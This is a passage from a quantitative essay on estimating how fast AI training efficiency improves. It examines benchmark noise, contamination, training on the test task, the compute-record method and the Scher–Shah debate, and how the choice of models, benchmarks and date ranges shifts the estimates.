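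An error of a few months matters much less for a trend that covers nearly two years. The ECI trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models. If each model's score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what the o1-mini interval implies, the trend's slope would have a standard error of about 0.8 points a year, or 6%. At a total log growth of 3.27 a year, a 6% error changes the growth factor for effective compute by about 1.2×. However, the errors are not independent, because the models were scored on many of the same benchmarks.

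Ho and colleagues' trend on the earlier index is less certain, partly because their interval also reflects real differences between models. They estimate a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If we hold $k$ at 0.168 and the growth of training compute at 4.5× a year, that interval implies an efficiency gain of between 3.2× and 12× a year.

Noise can cause larger errors through the compute slope, because some of the small models that determine it have very uncertain scores. The smallest Llama 3.1 model scores 115.4, with an interval from 104.2 to 121.4, and the largest scores 129.0. Their training compute differs by a factor of about 53, so the index rises by about 3.4 points for each unit of log compute. If the small model's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the slope would be 6.2, close to the 6.6 that the same calculation gives for LLaMA 2. If it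 were at the top, the slope would be 1.9. The low Llama 3.1 slope, which implied an efficiency gain of 20× a year instead of 4×, could therefore be partly due to noise. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Meta's own MMLU scores also show a low slope. The calculation also exaggerates the uncertainty if the two models' errors tend to go in the same direction.

### Why records favor lucky scores

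A model is more likely to set a capability record if its score is too high by chance, just as it is more likely to set a low-compute record if its compute is underestimated. Record-setters' scores therefore overstate their capability on average. In the ECI data, GPT-5 Pro set a record with a score 0.3 points above GPT-5's, although its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Claude Fable 5 and missed the record by 0.9 points, and both models' intervals are more than five points wide. Slightly different measurement errors could have changed which of these models count as record-setters.

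Suppose five equally capable models compete for a record and their scores have independent errors of 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, which is equivalent to six weeks of progress. A constant bias wouldn't affect the trend, but the bias would grow if more models competed. With 20 models it would be 2.8 points, and an increase from five models to 20 over two years would add about half a point a year to the trend. That would multiply the estimated yearly growth factor of effective compute by about 1.1.

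Changes in noise can have the opposite effect. GPT-4's interval is 9.3 points wide, almost twice as wide as o1-mini's. If early scores are noisier, early records are likely to be more inflated than later ones, which makes the trend too flat. The net effect could make the trend too steep or too flat, but it is probably small compared with the uncertainty in $k$.

### Benchmarks that labs report and those they do not

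Developers can raise scores without a matching rise in general capability by training on leaked questions, training heavily on the kinds of task in the test, or reporting only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they publish, and tries to limit the effect by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. These steps don't help if the developer trained the model for the test.

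Ho and colleagues looked for such effects in their index by comparing benchmarks that labs report with those they do not. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, Ho and colleagues compared only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. From these, they took the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with the most model scores and estimated every model's capability separately from each set.

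Two separately fitted indices have different scales, so the sets must share at least one benchmark as an anchor. Ho and colleagues tried each benchmark as the anchor in turn and averaged the results. (They describe 19 benchmarks but report 20 anchors.) On average, models scored 0.12 index units higher on the reported set.

To test whether chance could explain this gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two sets and measured the difference again, 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits often produced a gap as large as the real one. They conclude that the test gives no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

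This does not rule out inflation. If the random differences are normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of at least 0.10 units. The data are then compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 0.3 units, which is more than half a year of progress. The test also cannot detect training that raises scores on both sets equally. But some of the gap may reflect real differences in skill. The unreported benchmarks include tests of geography from photographs, visual physics and computer-aided design, and models may be worse at those.

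Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, but it is over a fifth at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year. It is closer to a sixth at 0.69 units a year, the faster rate they find after an apparent acceleration in April 2024.

The error in estimated effective-compute growth depends on how quickly the inflation built up. If 0.12 units accumulated over two years, the index rose by an extra 0.06 a year, and the estimated annual growth factor is too high by a factor of $e^{0.06/0.168}$, or about 1.4. An apparent efficiency gain of 6× a year would then actually be about 4.2×.

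| Time over which inflation built up | True gain if inflation is 0.12 units | True gain if inflation is 0.3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9× | 1.0× |
| 2 years | 4.2× | 2.5× |
| 4 years | 5.0× | 3.8× |

All the figures in the table start from an apparent gain of 6× a year. The test measures only a gap between two sets of benchmarks, so we can't use it to determine which row is right. It also doesn't cover older benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions have had more time to leak.

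### Measurements of contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. This can happen by accident when developers collect text from the web, where people post benchmark files and discuss the solutions.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original questions with accuracy on paraphrases, because a model that has memorized a question should do worse when the wording changes. They first checked this method on models that other researchers had fine-tuned with known exposure to the tests. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the original wording by 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, while training on legitimate practice questions made almost no difference.

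Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models and four older benchmarks. Ranking the models by original or paraphrased questions gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Differences in contamination between models had a median of zero and a 95th percentile of 3.5 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and scores near 50%, a difference of 3.5 points corresponds to about 0.05 index units, or one month of progress. They conclude that contamination is mostly uniform, so it raises scores without changing the ranking.

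A correct ranking does not guarantee a correct growth rate. If every model released in 2024 gained two points from leaked questions and every model released in 2026 gained ten, each year's ranking would be right but the trend would be too steep. Xiao and Cheng's results are still mildly reassuring about the models they studied, because most of the newer ones showed little more contamination than Llama 2, their baseline. But they tested no models newer than the Llama 3 generation, and their main method cannot detect models that were trained on the paraphrases.

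Another test for contamination, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used models' scores on the older MATH-500 problem set to predict their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its problems. Among 90 models, those released afterward did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test can't detect inflation that affects both sets equally, and Zhang and colleagues do not rule out modest contamination.

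They also estimated the highest scores that open models typically reach with a given amount of training compute. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, this limit barely changed on four of six benchmarks. Rapidly growing contamination should have raised it, so contamination probably wasn't growing fast enough to explain much progress on those four benchmarks.

Evidence from late 2026 is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models without post-training). It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

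The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Approximate inflation in index units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% | 0.03 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% | 0.32 |

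The last column is our rough conversion, which treats the whole set as one benchmark with a slope of 3. The adjustment overcorrects when a model could have solved a leaked question without having seen it. It also misses questions that a model has memorized but did not write out word for word.

If inflation at the frontier grew by only 0.03 units over a year, the estimated growth factor would be too high by a factor of 1.2. If it grew by as much as ERNIE's inflation, the estimate would be almost seven times too high. None of the four sets capability records, so their inflation matters more for methods that include weaker models. An open model with inflated scores can look like a new low-compute record, and an extra 0.1 units of inflation would make it look 1.8 times as efficient as it is. Open models also make up a large share of the models with reliable compute figures, and Epoch AI notes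 some evidence that their developers optimize for benchmarks more aggressively.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs that contamination is growing from one version of a model to the next. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. In a separate comparison of 89 coding tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop could be because the modified tasks were harder. But if score inflation among the most capable models has started to grow like this, estimates that use 2026 scores will be more biased than those that use 2025 scores.

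### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by training it on other multiple-choice tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied how much of the apparent progress comes from this practice. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

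*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* tests 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and groups them by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to the main training run. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

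Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage at equal compute almost vanished. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Fine-tuning only some of the older models on the same data gave them a lead over the rest much like that of the newer generation, and fine-tuning all of them equally removed it.

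Changing the format of the questions helped separate the effect of task practice from that of memorization. Newer models had no clear lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format, which scores the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. They had a large lead when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice with lettered options. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the questions were switched away from multiple choice. Practice at multiple choice would explain this pattern, which memorized questions would not easily produce.

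Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of training compute, before and after the newer models arrived. The area between the two curves, a measure of progress, shrank by a factor of six once all models had the same preparation. If the logarithm of a 6× yearly efficiency gain shrank by the same factor, the gain would be only about 1.35× a year. This comparison is rough because the area is not itself an efficiency gain.

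Whether to subtract this progress depends on what effective compute is meant to measure. If it is the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, training on the task is a real efficiency gain that takes little compute. If the score is a proxy for broad capability, better multiple-choice technique should not count. Gains in mathematics are harder to classify, because practice on word problems may teach a model to solve problems that people have. Fine-tuning all the models can also hide a real advantage of newer models, by giving older ones skills that the newer ones gained from better training data.

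*Training on the Test Task* may also understate what the newer methods can do, because many of the newer models were trained on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes them look less efficient at equal training compute. The 56 models predate reasoning models, so the sixfold reduction may not apply to the 2025 index. That index draws on many more kinds of test, including agent tasks and research-level mathematics, where skill at multiple-choice questions helps little. Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks doesn't establish how much task training contributes to scores on the index, since practice at coding or mathematics could raise scores on both sets.

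## How the choice of models, benchmarks and dates changes the estimate

Even with perfect scores and compute figures, an analyst would still have to choose which models, benchmarks and years to use. These choices change the estimate most when a method fits lines to a handful of record-setting models. Removing one model can then change the estimate from 70× a year to almost no progress.

### How the compute-record method works

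The compute-record method follows the lowest training compute that any developer has needed to reach a given capability. It has four steps:

1. Fix a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index.
2. Find the first model that reached it. Its training compute is the starting record.
3. Go through the later models that reached the level, in order of release, and keep each one that used less compute than every model before it.
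4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates.

If the line falls by $s$ orders of magnitude a year, the compute required falls by a factor of $10^s$ a year. The analyst then repeats the steps at other levels and combines the slopes.

Scher and Ho et al. both use this method, but with different rules. Scher counts every model that scores at or above a given level, so one capable model trained with little compute can set records at many levels at once. Ho et al. use bands 0.3 index units wide, ignore models above the top of the band, and require at least three records to fit a line, while Scher requires only two.

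A line through records that are close together in time can give almost any yearly rate. If two records are $T$ years apart and each compute estimate has an error of $\sigma$ orders of magnitude, the slope between them has an error of

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{T}.$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, the yearly factor is uncertain by about 1.6× when records are two years apart, and by more than 100,000× when they are a month apart. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute, which converts to a rate of $5^{12}$ a year. In Scher's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3, at the same capability level, with about an order of magnitude less estimated compute. He points out that methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

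### Scher's thirteen capability levels

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and applied the method at scores from 5 to 65 in steps of 5. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. He also repeated each calculation with one record-setting model removed. He updated the list of records each time, because removing one record-setting model can make another model a record-setter.

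| Score | Models reaching it | Records | Period of the records | Fall in compute per year | Range when one model is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 7.8× to 33× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
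| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8.5× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× | n/a |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | n/a |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7× | n/a |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | Sep 2025 | n/a | n/a |

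The median of the twelve measurable slopes is 16× a year. Scher's other headline figure, 57× a year, is a weighted average of the slopes, taken on a logarithmic scale. He chose the weights by hand, giving zero weight to levels of 50 and above and similar weights to the other nine levels.

The exact weights hardly matter, since weighting the nine levels equally gives 55×, close to Scher's weighted average of 57×. The choice of levels matters more. Including all twelve equally gives about 30×, and leaving out the level at 45 reduces the weighted average to about 25×. The records at that level span only seven months, during which the fitted line falls by a factor of roughly 300. Extending that pace to a full year gives the 30,000× figure. The median stays at 16× or 17× under all these changes, which is a good reason to prefer it.

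The twelve slopes are also not independent, because some of the series share start or end points. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, starts the series at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The last records at 15, 20 and 25 all date from 15 July 2025, and those at every level from 30 to 50 date from 10 September. GPT-4 was probably not the first model to score 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3 but is left out because it has no compute estimate. If it used less compute than GPT-4, as seems likely, the true decline at the lowest level is slower than 16×.

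As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, which came out 7.5 months earlier and used 11 times as much training compute. That is a rate of at least 46× a year. Reasoning accounts for some of the improvement, because the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. But even the two base models, which have no reasoning training, performed about equally well. The comparison shows that fast catch-up happens, but not that it is typical, because Scher picked the pair partly for being unusually efficient.

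### The same method on another index

Ho and colleagues get a lower median of 10× a year, with individual rates from 2× to 400×. Their overlapping bands make it easy to see how much the boundaries matter.

| Capability band | Models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
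| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 lowers the rate from 300× to 10×. A shift of 0.1 units is about two months of progress at the capability frontier, and nobody has a reason to prefer one band to the other. The geometric mean of the ten rates is about 15×, half the geometric mean of the rates for Scher's twelve levels.

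Ho and colleagues consider these estimates less reliable than their main one and use them only as a check. Ho hasn't changed his mind much since. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which contains his survey of estimates, he treats rates like 30,000× as dubious outliers and recommends the median, but says such results somewhat undermine his trust in the method.

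### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors on the capability index, objected that Scher's results depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He thought Meta and xAI had used a great deal of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with less compute without being especially good. He suggested giving one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

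Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only at the level of 25, and isn't the most influential model even there. Grok 3 matters more, but without it the rate at 45 is still more than 3,000× a year. Neither model sets a record at 30, 35 or 40, where the rates are 17×, 26× and 17×. When he repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

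Shah accepted that he had been wrong about what drove the results and said he should have noticed how much the line at 25 depends on EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. But he still thought that a fall from 57× to 44× was large for two models, and probably due to Grok 3 alone, so he preferred the median.

Scher and Shah also disagreed about what the spread of results means. Scher had criticized Ho and colleagues for distrusting this method because of limited data, when their preferred method gets its compute slope from only twelve models. Shah distrusted this method mainly because its answers vary widely and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter, rather than because the dataset is small. Scher agreed that no particular number was trustworthy, but noted that most of the range lies well above the 3× a year he had previously believed.

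The tests that remove one model support Scher on this narrower point. Even the lowest rates at the nine levels in his table have a median of 9× a year. The exception is the level of 10, where the rate falls from 70× to 1.2× without GPT-4. But removing models one at a time can't reveal an error that many of them share. Shah thinks rates of 16× to 26× are still somewhat too high, because newer models' scores may be more inflated and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use.

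Scher and Shah ended with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training with an estimated $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later a model would reach 65 with $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Shah predicted about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an interval from roughly 4× to 60×. He cautioned that this measure would tend to overstate catch-up progress as he defines it.

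### Closed and distilled models

The method can include only models with a compute estimate, which leaves out many closed ones. Omitting an early, efficient model makes the series start too high and fall too fast, while omitting a late one makes the final record too high and the fall look too slow. Shah expects the second effect to be larger overall, which would make the true rate higher than the measured one.

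OpenAI's o1 is a likely example of the first effect. Scher says it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. If it used a tenth as much, the series at 45 would begin two months earlier and an order of magnitude lower, and a line between its end points would fall by about 120× a year instead of 30,000×. That change alone would lower the weighted average over all levels from 57× to about 30×, but would not change the median.

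A tiny difference in score can also change when a series starts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 49.9, which the Artificial Analysis website rounds to 50. Scher used the unrounded score, so the series at 50 starts in August 2025. With the rounded score, it would have started in February 2025.

Including distilled models changes estimates less than one might expect, at least when those estimates come from model families. When Ho and colleagues include them, their main estimate falls from 6× to about 5× a year. The fall is odd because distilled models look unusually efficient, which should raise the estimate. It is probably noise, since the 95% interval for the yearly rise in method quality runs from 0.0 to 0.5 with these models included. Also, the trend follows models that set capability records, few of which are likely to be heavily distilled.

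The compute-record method should be much more sensitive to distillation, because a small model trained with a strong teacher is the kind of model that sets a low-compute record. Scher's data include such models.

### Which benchmarks go into the index

The choice of benchmarks has a smaller effect on the trend in the capability index. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random fraction of their benchmarks. The median rise was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. If we keep the compute slope $k$ at 0.168, effective compute grows 13× to 45× a year over that range, and the efficiency part is 2.9× to 10×.

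That calculation may overstate the effect. Dropping benchmarks can stretch or shrink the whole scale, which multiplies $\Delta C$ and $k$ by the same factor and leaves $\Delta C/k$ unchanged. The published test covers only the trend in capability, so we can't tell how much of the variation would cancel in this ratio. On the other hand, random dropping keeps roughly the same mix of benchmarks, so it can't show what would happen if the whole collection leaned too heavily towards, say, mathematics.

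The weight of each benchmark is partly arbitrary. The fit uses one overall score per model for each benchmark, so a model's answers to MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single number. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight without changing any question or answer. Fitting individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks have only overall scores available.

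Scher's index works differently, because it is a plain average of ten benchmarks. An extra ten percentage points on any of them raises the index by one point. In a fitted index, the value of those ten points depends on where they fall on the S-shaped curve. A rise from score $p_1$ to $p_2$ on a benchmark with slope $\alpha$ corresponds to a capability gain of

$$\Delta C=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right).$$

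Going from 50% to 60% is therefore worth $0.41/\alpha$, and going from 85% to 95% is worth $1.21/\alpha$, three times as much. The average gives both gains the same weight. Scher acknowledges this problem, noting that ten more points on tau-bench, a test of AI agents, are easier to gain than ten more on MMLU, where the best models have almost no room left to improve.

We can see how much the scales differ by comparing three models that appear on both Scher's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

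| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21.5 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.9 | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 65.9 | 145.0 |

One ECI point corresponds to 1.8 points on the Artificial Analysis index between the first two models and 5 points between the last two. Scher's levels, which are evenly spaced on the Artificial Analysis index, are therefore closer together on the ECI among recent models, with four of the thirteen falling within about three ECI points.

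This stretching would not matter by itself, because the compute-record method depends only on whether a model reached a given level. But the average also includes newer tests of agents, and Scher notes that hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier. Old models therefore look weak, and newer ones can match them with very little compute. He defends including these tests on the grounds that people care about the tasks they use AI for now. That is reasonable for someone asking how little compute a developer would need to match today's models, but the resulting rate describes progress on today's tasks rather than those of 2023.

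### Which years go into the trend

Ho and colleagues normally use data from 2023 onward. When they add about 100 earlier scores, the capability trend falls from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46. Early data are sparse, so the capability estimates for models from those years are very uncertain. But progress may also have been slower then.

The pace may also have changed within the data since 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines and found that the best place for the break was April 2024, with a rise of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. This is weak evidence on its own. The ratio of 1.95 is just short of their threshold of a twofold increase, and in simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure still detected one 38% of the time on average.

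Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the break with data going back to December 2021. It puts the best-fitting break at 8 April 2024. The ECI frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of resamples, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. The date of the break is much less certain and could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

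Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. In its data to September 2026, the frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year for reasoning models.

To compare all these trends, we need $k$ on the ECI scale. Ho and colleagues list capabilities for 17 models that also have an ECI score. A line fitted to the two sets of scores gives about 24 ECI points per index unit, so a slope of 0.168 converts to about 4.0 ECI points.

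| Trend used | Rise per year | $\Delta C/k$ | Growth of effective compute per year | Efficiency part, if training compute grows 4.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, 2023 onward | 0.55 units | 3.27 | 26× | 5.9× |
| Index, with earlier data | 0.42 units | 2.50 | 12× | 2.7× |
| Index, before April 2024 | 0.352 units | 2.10 | 8× | 1.8× |
| Index, after April 2024 | 0.689 units | 4.10 | 60× | 13× |
| ECI, before April 2024 | 8.3 points | 2.08 | 8× | 1.8× |
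| ECI, after April 2024 | 15.5 points | 3.88 | 48× | 11× |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | 6 points | 1.50 | 4.5× | 1.0× |
| ECI, reasoning models | 14 points | 3.50 | 33× | 7.4× |

The choice of years changes the efficiency part about sevenfold, from 1.8× before the break to 13× after it, a wider range than randomly dropping benchmarks produces. The rate may really have changed, so this difference need not be an error. If the rate did change, a forecast for the next year should give more weight to the later period, and an average since 2023 would fit neither period well.

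The 1.0× efficiency gain for non-reasoning models would mean that methods did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which is hard to believe. The figure of 4.5× a year probably overstates the growth in training compute for those models, since most of the leading models after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If training compute among the record-setting models had only tripled over those two years, it would have grown 1.75× a year, leaving an efficiency gain of about 2.6× a year. An analyst who changes the period for capability therefore has to use the same period for training compute.

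The conversion between scales also adds uncertainty, because the same model families can give quite different slopes when the index changes. If we calculate $k$ directly from the current ECI scores of the smallest and largest models in Meta's three families, the average is about 5.1 instead of 4.0. Estimated growth of effective compute in the reasoning period then falls from 33× to 16× a year, and the efficiency part falls from 7.4× to 3.5×.

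Whether an acceleration appears depends on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It finds none in the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its scores could easily fail to show a change.

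For the three accelerating measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that the data can't establish a precise growth rate. If progress is accelerating smoothly, there is no single growth rate, and the estimate will rise as newer models are added to the data.

The arrival of reasoning models also brought a one-off jump in ECI scores. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 ECI points above the line for non-reasoning models, or roughly a threefold rise in effective compute at $k=4.0$. Fitting a single line through both periods would spread this jump over several years and count it as steady growth.

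The end date matters for a similar reason. A trend fitted only to record-setting models leaves out the time since the last record. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set the last record in June 2026, at 162.5 points, and by late August the trend line had risen to 165, a gap within the normal scatter around the line. In one check, Epoch AI's earlier report avoided this problem by using the best score available on each day, so that a period without a record counted as no progress. The report found the same overall pattern of acceleration with this method.

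## Assumptions about the shape of the relationship

Every growth estimate from the capability index relies on the equation $C=k\ln F+b$, which assumes that:

- one number, $C$, can describe a model's capability;
- that number rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$;
- better methods raise the line (a higher $b$) but leave its slope $k$ alone.

The index also needs an assumption about how benchmark scores depend on capability. This assumption seems to matter least. Ho and colleagues use a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, but they also tried a clipped line, which is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. If the two are equally steep in the middle, the clipped line reaches 100% where the sigmoid is still at 88%, so they differ considerably at high scores. The sigmoid explains 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%, so we can't tell from the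 data which is right. However, most models have some scores in the middle range, where the curves nearly agree. But on the hardest benchmarks most models score close to zero, so estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty depend heavily on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues think these estimates are somewhat too high.

### Capability as a single number

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture what a model can do, but they use one for simplicity. To see how much information this loses, they predicted each model's benchmark scores from its estimated capability. The predictions explain 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

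Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests geography from photographs, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation. The first is general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", is strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

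These specialties would distort the compute slope if extra compute improved some of them and not others. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of that in open models. Three components account for about 95% of the variation across their six benchmarks, and only the first rises clearly with training compute. A single index is therefore a reasonable measure of the effect of compute.

A benchmark index is a poorer measure of what methods do, because developers can aim their data and post-training at particular skills. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters typically reach. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, which span 2022 to 2026, that score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of the MATH problem set, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the gain in mathematics is more than three times as large. These figures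 hold model size constant rather than compute, and the newer models probably trained on more text, so not all of the gain comes from better methods. But they suggest that efficiency gains differ by skill, and that an index averages those gains with weights that depend on which benchmarks it includes.

### A straight line in log compute

If we put the equation for $C$ into the curve for benchmark scores, the predicted score becomes

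$$\sigma\big(\alpha k\ln F+\alpha(b-D)\big),$$

which is a sigmoid in log compute. Zhang and colleagues tested this shape on about 5,000 post-trained models from a public leaderboard. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute exceed. They fitted this upper boundary with a sigmoid whose floor and ceiling could vary, and compared it with a flexible curve that can take almost any shape as long as it never falls.

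On later models, the two curves had nearly the same prediction error. The sigmoid was slightly better calibrated, with an average error of 2.2 percentage points in the share of models below the boundary, compared with 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a boundary that ignores compute. If the relationship were strongly bent, the flexible curve would probably have predicted better. However, the adjustable ceiling could account for some diminishing returns, so this is decent evidence that the relationship is roughly straight, but not that it is exactly straight.

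*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also treats the relationship as close to a straight line. It uses a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of log compute, from a regression across models, while the slope converted from Ho and colleagues' model families is 4.0 points. At 6.5 points, the 14-point yearly rise since reasoning models arrived implies that effective compute grows 8.6× a year. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, efficiency grows 1.9× at the 6.5-point slope and 7.4× at the 4.0-point slope, so the estimates differ by a factor of about four even though both assume a nearly straight line. The paper mentions no date term in its regression, and leaving one out tends to make the slope too high.

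### Task time horizons in place of an index

Whitfill and colleagues avoid the capability index by using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon $Y$ is a power of effective compute. With $A$ for the efficiency gain,

$$\ln Y=\gamma\,(\ln F+\ln A)+\text{constant},\qquad \Delta\ln A=\frac{\Delta\ln Y}{\gamma}-\Delta\ln F.$$

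This is the same subtraction as before, with $\ln Y$ in place of $C$ and $\gamma$ in place of $k$. They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%.

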